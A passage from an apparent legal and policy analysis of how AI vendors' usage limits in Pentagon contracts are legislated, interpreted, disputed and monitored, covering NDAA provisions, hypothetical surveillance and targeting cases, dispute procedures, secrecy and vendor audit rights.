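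Other Democrats proposed similar limits. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would bar most fully autonomous weapons and the domestic surveillance of Americans, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would give a human commander the final say over what an autonomous weapon does, Gizmodo reported. It would also require detailed records of how the military chose its targets and protect whistleblowers. The last two provisions partly address secrecy, because they preserve evidence and make it safer for insiders to report a violation.

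The most likely route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the sections on military AI largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft.

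The Senate draft would require commanders and operators to have "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". This means they would have to understand the situation in which they use a weapon and be able to supervise it, intervene or stop it. Weapons would have to allow people to take manual control and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to test them in realistic conditions and record their failures, although the administration has proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds.

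Just Security reports that the Senate draft bans the same three uses as Slotkin's bill, but without the waiver. The draft doesn't address the waiver process in the Pentagon's own directive, so it is unclear whether that process would survive.

This is still not a ban on autonomous weapons. Liang notes that the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. A drone that fires by itself while a soldier watches and can stop it would probably be legal. The draft is also less specific than the other Democratic proposals about domestic surveillance, where Anthropic's argument relied most on gaps in existing law. It would therefore probably do more to settle the dispute over weapons than the one over surveillance.

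The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). This version leaves much more to the Pentagon, which would have a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The update would have to cover subjects such as testing, human intervention and who is responsible for a use of force. It would also have to cover AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, which would include many of the tools the military already uses to find and rank targets.

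The Senate's prohibitions mostly don't cover those tools. If a model nominates a target and an officer approves it, the ban on autonomous killing doesn't apply, however little the officer checked. The model's mistakes can still matter a great deal. In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Today's systems may be much better, but an officer who approves hundreds of targets could miss errors that a slower process would have caught.

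Some support for legislation comes from outside the Democratic Party. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, said that AI in mission and target planning "begs for legislative oversight", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cited Vice President JD Vance's calls to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands.

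*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the Senate version had passed only in committee. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to put strong limits in the final act. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the compromise text. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it could appear within days.

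The compromise could keep or drop any of these provisions. If the Senate's bans survive, the lawful-use clauses that OpenAI and Google signed will permit less than they did at signing. If only the House's instructions survive, the Pentagon will write most of the new rules itself. Either way, the provisions mainly govern the Pentagon's own conduct, so a vendor could still ask for stricter limits and the Pentagon could still refuse. The separate Senate bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, unless lawmakers pass them first.

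## Who settles an ambiguous case

Contracts and statutes both leave some cases ambiguous. Settling these cases involves three questions that people often treat as one: who decides first, who can review that decision, and whether the review happens before or after the use. A right of review is much less useful if it begins only after the operation is over.

On paper, the customer makes the first decision under a lawful-use clause, and the vendor makes it under a vendor-defined limit. In practice, the person using the system usually makes it. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, so an analyst with a doubtful request, or a Pentagon lawyer, had to apply Anthropic's policy without Anthropic's involvement. Michael also interpreted Anthropic's terms himself. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he complained in his March memorandum on the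 supply-chain risk that Anthropic had questioned a use that its terms "clearly permitted".

A vendor gets a real say before the use only if its own software stands between the user and the answer, as OpenAI's does.

| Contract | First decision on paper | First decision in practice | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the Pentagon | Pentagon | Pentagon staff, unless OpenAI's filters block the request | OpenAI can object, mostly after the use |
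| Google and the Pentagon, as reported | Pentagon | Pentagon staff; Google adjusts filters on request | Google has no veto over lawful decisions |
| Anthropic's government policy | Anthropic | Pentagon staff | Anthropic, if it learns of the use |
| Ordinary commercial contract | Vendor | Customer, unless the vendor's filters block the request | Vendor can often act at once; customer complains afterwards |

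An ordinary customer that loses access has to complain or sue to get it back, but with the Pentagon, the vendor usually has to complain, because the Pentagon has already used the system in the disputed way.

### Profiles built from bought data

Suppose a Pentagon agency buys phone-location records from a data broker. The agency asks an AI model to match the records with public social media posts and write profiles of two million US residents, covering where they sleep, which meetings they attend and what they think of the government. Whether this is legal is a hard question.

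Government lawyers can argue that a purchase isn't a search under the Fourth Amendment, since the broker sells willingly and other customers can buy the same records. Courts also generally see little privacy in posts that anyone can read. *Carpenter*, the 2018 Supreme Court decision on phone-location records, raises doubt about these arguments, but the government in that case had demanded the records from phone companies, so the Court did not rule on purchases. Astral Codex Ten nevertheless treats some phone-location data as the main exception to the government's freedom to analyze what it buys. A court might also find that the combined profile invades privacy even if no single part of it does.

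The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act mainly regulates wiretaps and other surveillance devices, physical searches, and some demands for records. Buying a file from a broker usually involves none of these, so the act probably doesn't apply.

Executive Order 12333 does cover the project if the agency belongs to the intelligence community. It lets these agencies collect information about U.S. persons only in listed categories and under procedures that the attorney general has approved. One category is publicly available information, which the Pentagon's 2016 manual on intelligence activities defines to include information that the public can buy. The order also tells agencies to use the least intrusive techniques feasible, but lawyers can interpret that requirement in many ways.

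The Privacy Act of 1974, a less famous law, might be the biggest obstacle. It generally bars agencies from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include authorized law enforcement. A file on people's political posts looks like such a record. OpenAI's published terms don't name the act, but their general reference to "applicable law" would include it.

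So two careful Pentagon lawyers could disagree about whether to approve the project. If the Pentagon approves it, a bare lawful-use clause gives the vendor very little basis for objecting. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by a former CIA lawyer, argues that a use that is only "arguably illegal" doesn't breach such a clause. This may be slightly overstated, because a court that later held the project unlawful could also find a breach. But the vendor would first have to win on an unsettled constitutional question.

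OpenAI's contract contains more than a lawful-use clause. Under its 28 February wording, the project could probably go ahead if the agency defined a foreign intelligence purpose, such as finding foreign agents. The 2 March additions make that much harder because they include a ban that explicitly covers commercially acquired data. SiliconANGLE (2026) called this coverage one of the most important changes, and it is decisive here because the agency bought that kind of data.

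The agency could still argue that it was looking for foreigners and that the citizens in the database were incidental, since the contract bans only intentional surveillance. The former CIA lawyer suspects that the Pentagon chose the phrase "U.S. persons and nationals" because it leaves out undocumented immigrants. Tillipman warns that "intentionally" may "swallow the prohibition" without a definition of "domestic surveillance" that covers foreseeable incidental results. The argument seems weak in this example, because an agency is very unlikely to write profiles of a million named citizens unintentionally.

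The choice of agency also matters. OpenAI says that intelligence agencies "like the NSA" would need a new agreement. Astral Codex Ten counts eight other intelligence agencies inside the Pentagon, and OpenAI's phrase may or may not cover an Army intelligence unit. The former CIA lawyer expects a clever official to choose Army intelligence anyway, because judges review its surveillance procedures less than the NSA's.

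Google's reported wording is harder to apply. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes a sentence saying that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". That last phrase could apply only to the weapons or also to the surveillance. If it applies to both, the agency could profile two million people as long as a supervisor oversaw the work. Courts have a customary rule of grammar to support each reading, so grammar alone wouldn't settle the question. The answer would also make little difference to Google, which has no right to veto a decision the government considers lawful.

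Anthropic's ban has no exception for lawful surveillance, so it doesn't matter whether the agency bought the data lawfully. Two million profiles look like mass surveillance in any ordinary sense. But Anthropic's policy also permitted foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, and the agency could have described the project that way. If the agency limited the project to 5,000 people, or to people on temporary visas, someone would have to decide whether 5,000 people counted as "mass" surveillance or whether visa holders counted as "Americans". Anthropic had the better claim to decide, but it could do so only if it learned about the project.

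### Choosing targets

Now suppose a model watches drone video, ranks 200 vehicles and recommends which to strike. An officer approves each strike after a few seconds.

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Here the officer intervenes every time, so the system probably isn't autonomous by this definition. The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" still applies, but the US government says that what is appropriate can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon, as Astral Codex Ten notes. The directive doesn't set a time for the officer's decision, and a few seconds might be appropriate for incoming missiles but far too short for cars in a city.

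The Pentagon does review some of these questions before use. Under the 2023 version of the directive, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials in the first review. The Pentagon conducts these reviews itself, and the deputy secretary can waive them for urgent military needs. A tool that only recommends targets may not need them.

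OpenAI's ban applies where law or policy "requires human control". The directive's phrase is "human judgment", which US diplomats have long preferred to "control" in international talks about autonomous weapons. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that department policy never requires human control, in which case the ban would forbid almost nothing. The former CIA lawyer similarly concludes that the paragraph on autonomous weapons "effectively achieves nothing". A court would probably resist a reading that leaves the clause with almost no effect. It might treat the two phrases as roughly equivalent, but it would then have to decide what level of judgment is appropriate, which judges would much rather leave to the military.

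Google's reported sentence mentions "target selection", so it fits this example better than OpenAI's. But it still leaves the same uncertainty, because it depends on what counts as "appropriate" human oversight, and it may not create a duty anyway.

Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare probably doesn't cover the example, because an officer approves each strike. Claude seems to have done comparable work, since Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets for the campaign in Iran through Palantir's Maven. The Pentagon could use Anthropic's acceptance of this work as evidence of what the ban means if Anthropic knew about it, but Anthropic's silence proves very little if it didn't.

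### How a court would read an unclear term

American courts start with the words of a contract and read them in the context of the whole document. They try to give every term some effect, and they usually let a specific term qualify a general one. A specific ban in OpenAI's contract would therefore normally limit the opening permission for all lawful purposes, though Astral Codex Ten is right to warn that the later clauses "do not automatically override" it. The bigger problem for OpenAI is that several of its bans refer back to the law.

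Words can also have a technical meaning if both sides work in the same trade, which could favor the Pentagon. According to Astral Codex Ten, intelligence officials have used "collecting" to mean searching a database rather than building one. By that definition, an agency could gather records on millions of people and deny that it had collected them. A vendor that doesn't want the intelligence agencies' definitions to apply should put its own definitions of words such as "surveillance" and "collect" in the contract.

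If the text remains unclear, a court can look at the negotiations and at how the two sides behaved under the contract. One side's private intent counts for little unless the other side knew about it. Drafts and emails can therefore be very valuable evidence, and Amodei and Michael exchanged many of them.

When all this fails, a court may apply the rule against the drafter and interpret an ambiguous term against the side that wrote it. This partly offsets a vendor's power to write its own limits. If a court couldn't tell whether 5,000 profiles were "mass surveillance" under Anthropic's policy, the rule would favor the Pentagon, because Anthropic wrote the policy. A customer that accepted a commercial usage policy with one click would have a stronger case, because it had no chance to negotiate. The rule would help neither side much with OpenAI's additions of 2 March, because OpenAI says it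 and the Pentagon wrote them together.

The government usually drafts federal contracts, so the rule often helps contractors. But a contractor that notices an obvious ambiguity, or should have, generally has to ask about it before signing. "Appropriate human oversight" is very obviously ambiguous, so if the government wrote those words, Google might have lost the benefit of the rule by signing without asking what they meant.

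### What limits "sole discretion"

A party can try to avoid these arguments by reserving a decision to its "sole discretion". OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, which is much the same thing.

Such a phrase gives a party wide but not unlimited discretion. American courts read a duty of good faith and fair dealing into nearly every contract, though they differ on how far it limits an express grant of discretion. A court mostly asks whether the party acted honestly and for a purpose the contract allows, and doesn't substitute its own judgment. OpenAI probably couldn't tighten its filters just to make the Pentagon pay more, but it probably could block the profiling project if it honestly believed the project was too close to mass surveillance, even if the Pentagon disagreed and a judge might have drawn the line elsewhere.

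The published OpenAI text gives the Pentagon a weaker form of authority. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", not "all purposes that the Pentagon considers lawful". The Pentagon decides first because it is using the system, but a court could later decide the legal question for itself. The same goes for Google. Its reported terms deny it a veto over "lawful" decisions, but that denial doesn't cover unlawful ones, at least in theory. A vendor should be very reluctant to accept a clause that makes the customer's legal opinion final, because that would remove even the possibility of a court deciding differently.

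The duty of good faith binds the government too, but judges presume that officials act in good faith, and a contractor needs strong evidence to show otherwise. An aggressive legal opinion alone wouldn't be enough.

### Disputes while the work continues

Suppose OpenAI learned of the profiling project and objected. If its contract followed the ordinary procurement rules, OpenAI would submit a written claim under the Contract Disputes Act to the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government. If the officer rejected the claim, OpenAI could appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. Further appeals could take years. The usual remedy is money, but it is hard to measure a vendor's financial loss when a customer uses its product to spy on other people.

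OpenAI would probably have to keep working during the dispute. The act lets agencies require this, and the standard disputes clause requires contractors to "proceed diligently" until the dispute ends. Trope applies the rule in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* to Google's work on Project Maven, which thousands of its employees wanted to cancel. Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel, and that if the contract followed the defense procurement rules, stopping would probably have put Google in material breach. Google finished the work and declined to seek a follow-on contract. Commercial contracts seldom require a vendor to keep working during a dispute.

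The rule may have a gap. The standard clause covers disputes "arising under" the contract, which may not include a complaint that the government has broken the contract outright. A stronger version covers such complaints too, and the Pentagon can use it when continued work is vital to national security. The Pentagon would very likely want that version for AI on classified networks.

A contractor that stops work also risks its reputation. Officials record each contractor's performance at least once a year, and other agencies consult those records when they choose suppliers. Trope counts this as a second reason why Google may have continued. A vendor with many government customers therefore has a motive to let a doubtful case pass.

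None of this applies automatically to other transaction agreements, where the two sides negotiate their own dispute terms. A vendor with enough bargaining power could ask for a right to pause one disputed use while everything else continued. But a vendor that negotiates carelessly could end up with no agreed process, and it is less settled which court would hear its case. The terms OpenAI has published don't include a dispute clause.

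The developer may not be able to bring a claim itself. A subcontractor generally can't bring its own claim against the government under the Contract Disputes Act, so if the Pentagon misused Claude inside Maven, Anthropic would have to persuade Palantir to bring one or rely on its private agreement with Palantir. An integrator that wants to keep its largest customer might be reluctant to help.

A vendor would want a court order that stops a disputed use before it happens. Courts rarely grant one against the government in a contract dispute, and they are especially cautious about the military. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend Anthropic's exclusion, it objected to "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict. That case was about choosing a supplier, not the meaning of a usage limit, but judges who hesitate to interfere with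 a purchase would probably be even more reluctant to interfere with an intelligence operation.

### What secrecy does to review

Secrecy weakens every stage of this process. A vendor can't object to a use it doesn't know about. If one of its security-cleared engineers notices the profiling project, the engineer may not be free to describe it to the company's lawyers unless they have clearance too.

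If the dispute reaches court, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence that would harm national security. The leading contract case began in 1991, when the Pentagon canceled the A-12, a stealth aircraft for the Navy, and said the contractors had defaulted. The contractors replied that the government had failed to share what it knew about stealth technology. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the courts couldn't decide this defense without exposing secrets, and it left both sides where they had stood when the lawsuit began. A vendor that needed classified prompts to prove misuse could likewise get no ruling on whether the Pentagon broke the contract.

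The people in the profiles would also struggle in court. They aren't parties to the contract, so they generally can't enforce it. They could sue under the Constitution or the Privacy Act, but they would have to show that the agency had harmed them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages or certainly would. The former CIA lawyer adds that a court could dismiss a challenge to a future use as premature, or leave a question about war powers to the elected branches.

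The public has even less information. Outsiders can't judge who has the authority to interpret a contract without knowing which text is the contract, and the papers The Intercept obtained left that unclear in OpenAI's case.

Courts can still review disputes that involve secret material. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears cases behind closed doors, and companies can argue before it. In 2007, Yahoo refused to obey surveillance orders and took its objections to that court. Yahoo lost and had to comply while it appealed, but a judge who could see the secret material considered its case. No similar court exists for the terms of AI contracts.

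### Can a contract freeze the law?

OpenAI says its agreement holds the Pentagon to today's surveillance and weapons rules even if those rules change. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said the company intended "lawful" to mean lawful on the date of signing. Astral Codex Ten and the lawyer it consulted considered this a highly unusual reading.

Parties can freeze a standard if they do so clearly. They can attach a dated document to the contract, or state that "applicable law" means the law on a particular day. Mining and oil companies sometimes negotiate "stabilization clauses" with governments to do this. Without such wording, OpenAI's stated intention helps mainly if the Pentagon shared that intention or knew of it when signing.

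The government can also make promises that survive a change in the law. In the 1980s, federal regulators promised favorable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing ones. Congress ended that treatment in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) the Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the law but the banks could claim damages for the broken promises. Courts are reluctant to read a contract as limiting the government's power to legislate. A frozen standard in an AI contract would restrict the government much less, since Congress could still permit a kind of surveillance while the Pentagon agreed not to use OpenAI's models for it.

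OpenAI's idea is workable, but two problems remain even if the full contract freezes the text perfectly. The first is that the frozen text can still be vague. Freezing the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 would preserve the words "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Pentagon lawyers could still reinterpret "appropriate". Tillipman makes the same point about surveillance law, where vendor and government agree only until the government's interpretation shifts. To freeze the interpretation too, the contract would have to include examples, such as a statement that the profiling project is forbidden whatever any later legal opinion concludes.

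The other problem is that a vendor with a frozen standard might win only damages for a use it had wanted to prevent. *Winstar* gave the banks a claim for money, years after Congress had acted.

In June, Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. The new version could soon show how effective OpenAI's frozen standard is, at least for the testing rules, which the contract cites by date.

### Whose law counts abroad

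Whether a use is lawful depends on which country's law applies. The Pentagon's contracts mostly leave the country implicit, and the laws OpenAI cites are all American. With a foreign government or a multinational company, the vendor has to choose which country's law to apply.

A British agency might need outside approval for the profiling project, while an American agency could approve it internally. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence service generally needs a warrant, approved by a judicial commissioner, to keep and examine a large set of personal data on people who are mostly of no interest to it. This applies even if the service bought the data. Under a contract that allows "all lawful purposes", the two agencies would then have different permissions for the same request to the same model.

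A governing-law clause doesn't necessarily settle which country's law defines "lawful use". If a contract names California law, a court will use that law to interpret the contract's words, but "lawful use" probably still refers to whatever law applies to the conduct. For a British ministry, that would mainly be British law, along with any American export rules that apply to the software.

Review is also harder when the customer is a foreign government. An American vendor may know little about the customer's law and so depend heavily on the customer's own lawyers. If the vendor sues in the United States, the government may claim immunity, although there is an exception for commercial activity. American courts are also reluctant to invalidate a foreign government's official acts on its own territory. A vendor would therefore find it very hard to prove in an American court that a foreign ministry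 had broken its own country's law. A ban written into the contract would be easier to enforce, preferably with an agreement to arbitrate, because the arbitrator would need to interpret only the contract.

Several countries' laws can apply to a single request from a multinational company. Suppose a retailer asks a model in Texas to combine location records and public posts on shoppers in Texas and Germany. This might be legal for the shoppers in Texas, but for those in Germany it would need a legal basis under the EU's data protection law, which the retailer might not have. A sensible contract would require the company to obey the law wherever the people in the data live, or to follow the strictest law that applies. Neither rule works if one country requires what another forbids, so the vendor and customer need to agree in advance which of them decides in that case, and whether the work stops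 in the meantime.

### Ways to share the decision

The vendor and the customer could share the authority to interpret the terms. A joint committee of security-cleared lawyers and engineers from both sides could discuss doubtful uses before they begin, combining the vendor's knowledge of the model with the customer's knowledge of the operation. But a committee with equal numbers from each side can deadlock, and if the customer has the casting vote, the vendor's members are only advisers.

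OpenAI's arrangements provide a small part of a process for settling ambiguous cases. The Pentagon planned to convene a working group with AI developers, cloud providers and its own officials, which OpenAI described as a forum for "ongoing dialogue". That description includes no power to decide a case. OpenAI also promises to keep cleared researchers "in the loop", but the national security lawyer whom Astral Codex Ten consulted doubted that the Pentagon would meaningfully include them in sensitive work.

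A neutral arbiter would avoid the deadlock. Large international construction projects often have a standing board of independent experts who decide disputes while work continues. Under one common set of terms, the board has 84 days to decide, and both sides must obey its decision unless a later settlement or arbitration changes it. An AI contract would need a much faster process and arbiters with security clearance. A US agency can agree to binding arbitration only under guidelines it has adopted for that purpose, and the Pentagon would probably dislike letting an outsider rule on military uses. It might accept an arbiter for civilian work, where the stakes are lower and less of the evidence is secret.

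The third option is to approve uses in advance. The former CIA lawyer wants vendors to be able to review novel uses and withdraw their product from bad ones. Michael objected that this kind of arrangement would be too slow. His memorandum accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role in the operational decision chain", referring to the phone calls for exceptions that he says it proposed in December. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought restrictions on operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

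Most approvals don't have to happen in an emergency. The contract could list permitted uses, such as translating intercepted foreign messages or targeting incoming missiles, and uses that need a written amendment, such as profiling residents with purchased data. The parties would then argue about missile defense months before any attack. OpenAI's arrangement for intelligence agencies is similar, except that it sorts users instead of uses, which is cruder but easier to check.

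No published AI contract appears to give a joint committee or a neutral arbiter the power to decide a doubtful case, though the redacted "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract might contain such a provision. Any such scheme also needs a rule on whether the disputed use may continue until there is a decision. If it continues, the agency could finish its two million profiles before losing the case. If it stops, the vendor can delay an operation just by objecting. The rule could depend on the use, so that missile defense continues during a dispute while the profiling project is paused.

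## What the vendor can see: monitoring and audit

If a Pentagon agency builds its two million profiles on a closed network and nobody outside the Pentagon hears of them, a contractual ban on surveillance depends on the agency's own staff to apply it. An inspector general (a government department's internal watchdog) or a journalist with a good source might notice, but neither is a party to the contract, so the vendor still has to learn enough to act.

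### Ways to find out

The quickest method is live monitoring, in which software reads each request and answer as it passes through the system. This works well when a single request is obviously forbidden. It would probably miss the profiling project if the agency asked for one profile at a time, because one profile looks much like an ordinary background check.

Stored logs would show two million similar requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* justifies keeping business customers' data on the grounds that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so software that checks each exchange and then discards it won't find the pattern. Logs still leave out whatever happens away from the model. They might show that a model recommended 200 targets, for example, but not whether an officer watched the video before approving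 them.

An auditor with a contractual right to inspect could ask for the data broker's invoice and the lawyers' memo, and interview the analysts. Those records and interviews are the best evidence of purpose, which matters under OpenAI's contract because its surveillance ban covers only intentional surveillance. But inspections are slow and occasional, and the auditor has to know which systems to ask about.

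A contract can also require the customer to report breaches. Reports are inexpensive and can cover places that outsiders may not enter. They help with accidents and with employees who break the rules, but they are nearly useless for ambiguous cases, because a customer that thinks a use is allowed would not see a breach to report.

Vendor staff on site can notice things that logs don't record, such as officers approving targets without reading about them. But an engineer sees only one team's work, and is usually there to make the system useful to that team.

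### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic had almost no ability to monitor or audit the use of Claude Gov. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found in August that the usage policy for Pentagon work was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce technically and could not check compliance with by reading prompts. The software recorded risk scores, but these could help only if someone on the government's side had access to them and chose to look.

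The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Anthropic could therefore see more of what an ordinary business did with Claude than of what the Pentagon did, although the Pentagon's uses worried it most.

The evidence for these findings came from Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, and the government didn't rebut it. Anthropic had a motive to stress its lack of access, since it was answering the charge that it might sabotage Claude. But the same evidence showed that Anthropic's two red lines had depended on the Pentagon's word, and a safety-minded company wouldn't want to exaggerate that.

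Anthropic did have some indirect sources of information. The July 2025 contracts approved all four companies to receive "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats", according to the papers The Intercept obtained. These briefings were meant to help the companies develop their technology, and the Pentagon could choose what to include. A vendor might learn from them what kinds of work its model did, but they weren't an audit.

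The vendor's other source of information was the integrator. An Anthropic executive used this channel, one of the few the company had, to ask Palantir about the Venezuela raid. Parloff's live notes from the July hearing record the government's lawyer, James Harlow, as saying that the prime contractor had grown concerned at "the mere asking of the question". Michael held the question against Anthropic in his memorandum. In September, the D.C. Circuit relied on a dispute over an overseas operation, which it said had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

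A vendor that expects to ask such questions should therefore have its right to ask them written into the contract. The clause could name the people on each side who may discuss a use and set a deadline for an answer, even if the answer is sometimes that the customer can't say. The customer would then have less reason to see a routine question as hostile.

The lack of access lasted into the Iran war. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the war's first day, he did not know, according to The Intercept.

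### Can OpenAI verify its red lines?

OpenAI says its deployment architecture will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers. If so, OpenAI can see far more than Anthropic could. But the claim is hard to assess, because alerts from a classifier on a classified network don't automatically reach OpenAI's headquarters. Classified clouds are separate from the public internet, and data can't leave them without the government's permission. For the verification to be independent, OpenAI's cleared staff would need to read the alerts themselves, without the Pentagon deciding which ones they see. OpenAI hasn't published terms that guarantee this.

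"Verify" also overstates what classifiers do. Suppose Pentagon staff send a million requests a day, and 100 of them cross a red line. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would produce about 1,090 alerts a day, only 90 of them real. Reviewers with security clearances would have to read them all, and ten breaches a day would still get through. Monitoring of this quality would be very useful for finding a large project that runs for months, but it couldn't show that no breach had happened.

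The engineers OpenAI places with military commands may help with monitoring, but they aren't there as inspectors. The contract amendment of 27 February describes their job as helping government employees set up and use the system. OpenAI also hasn't explained what its cleared safety researchers can look at.

The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, which might answer some of these questions. The heading could refer to OpenAI's oversight of the Pentagon's use, the Pentagon's oversight of OpenAI's service, or users' supervision of the model. Because of the redaction, readers can't tell whether the section gives OpenAI a right to read alerts, for example, or gives the Pentagon a right to withhold them.

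The released Google and xAI documents contain no oversight section, but they don't include those companies' agreements for classified networks, where one would most likely appear. The Pentagon also changed its account to The Intercept of which OpenAI papers were final. It is therefore hard to tell from these files whether OpenAI can see more than its competitors.

### How the route changes the view

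A vendor sees the most when customers send requests directly to its servers. If a customer goes through an integrator, the vendor may see only the integrator's account, with requests from many customers mixed together. The vendor could notice that someone was building profiles without knowing whether that was a police force or a marketing firm. To find out, it would need help from the integrator, which may have promised its customers confidentiality.

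Renting the model through a cloud provider can have a similar effect, but the contract can change that. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a page of terms for its most capable models, applies the same data rules on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as on Anthropic's own service. By default, prompts and answers are stored for at least 30 days, and automated systems check them for harmful content.

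Encrypting data under the customer's own keys mainly limits the vendor's access to stored records. The model normally has to process a request in readable form, so live classifiers can still check the text. But the customer can later refuse to unlock the logs, which may leave an investigator with nothing readable. If the vendor has agreed not to retain data, there are no logs to unlock, and it has to catch a breach as it happens or rely on other evidence.

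### Who keeps the records in commercial contracts

In June 2026 Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* says that the rule overrode earlier agreements not to keep data, and that Anthropic would log any human access and wouldn't train on the data. A vendor could thus see much more of what its customers do by changing the terms for its newest product.

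Many customers, especially in regulated industries, told Anthropic that they couldn't easily use a model whose vendor kept their data. A bank, for example, may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts when another company starts holding its data. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic was relaxing the requirement by early September, but the headline overstates the change. The November terms still make 30-day retention the default, and they offer zero retention only to eligible organizations, for their internal business applications and for a limited time. Anthropic's usage policy and live classifiers still apply to those customers, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

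Zero retention is meant to be an interim arrangement until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is available. Anthropic designed that system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from the fall. A customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of activity for patterns and sends warnings to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to review them. One bank that endorsed the system described the division of responsibility as "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

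According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety Processing in August. It looks for misuse across related interactions without retaining customers' data, but it sends OpenAI a "narrowly defined safety signal."

| Arrangement | Who keeps the records | Who gets the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov at the Pentagon | Not Anthropic | Not Anthropic |
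| OpenAI on classified networks | Not published | OpenAI runs the classifiers; who reads the alerts is not public |
| Anthropic's most capable commercial models, by default | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Anthropic |
| The same models with temporary zero retention | Nobody | Anthropic, from live classifiers only |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage and fully automated review | Customer | Customer |
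| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Nobody, under zero retention | OpenAI, as a limited signal |

Anthropic's new system warns the customer, so it is much better suited to catching rogue users and stolen accounts than breaches the customer has approved. If a thief steals a bank employee's password and uses Claude to plan a cyberattack, the bank wants to know and will probably act. If the customer's management ordered the forbidden use, the warning goes to the people responsible for it. Anthropic's examples of what the software looks for, such as offensive cyber work and stolen credentials, mostly fit the first kind of case. A signal to the vendor could also reveal an approved breach, but a very narrow signal may not contain enough detail to prove it.

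### When the customer audits the vendor

Many audit rights let the customer audit the vendor. Under the EU's data protection law, a company that processes personal data for a customer must let that customer audit it. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has also required banks and other financial firms to obtain rights of access, inspection and audit from technology suppliers that support their critical functions. These rules protect the customer's data and operations, but they don't help a vendor learn whether a customer has broken a usage policy.

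Large suppliers often offer an outside auditor's certificate so that each customer doesn't have to send its own inspectors. Anthropic, for instance, cites its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. The certificate is evidence that the company has procedures for handling risk and follows them, but a hospital couldn't use it to predict whether Claude will refuse a particular medical question.

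Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, the department and its cloud providers also test it. They run prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with earlier baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests. OpenAI's products get similar scrutiny. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved one for unclassified work after months of security testing.

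Pentagon officials argued in court that Anthropic could encode restrictions that the department had no way to monitor, Courthouse News reported. The complaint is reasonable, but the department could at least test the model before using it, whereas Anthropic had no comparable way to check how the department used it.

The GSA's final clause for civilian agencies also lets the customer see more than the vendor. It allows the government to test a model and requires the contractor to report weakened guardrails within days. The reported terms do not require an agency to tell the vendor how it uses the model.

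### What an audit would test

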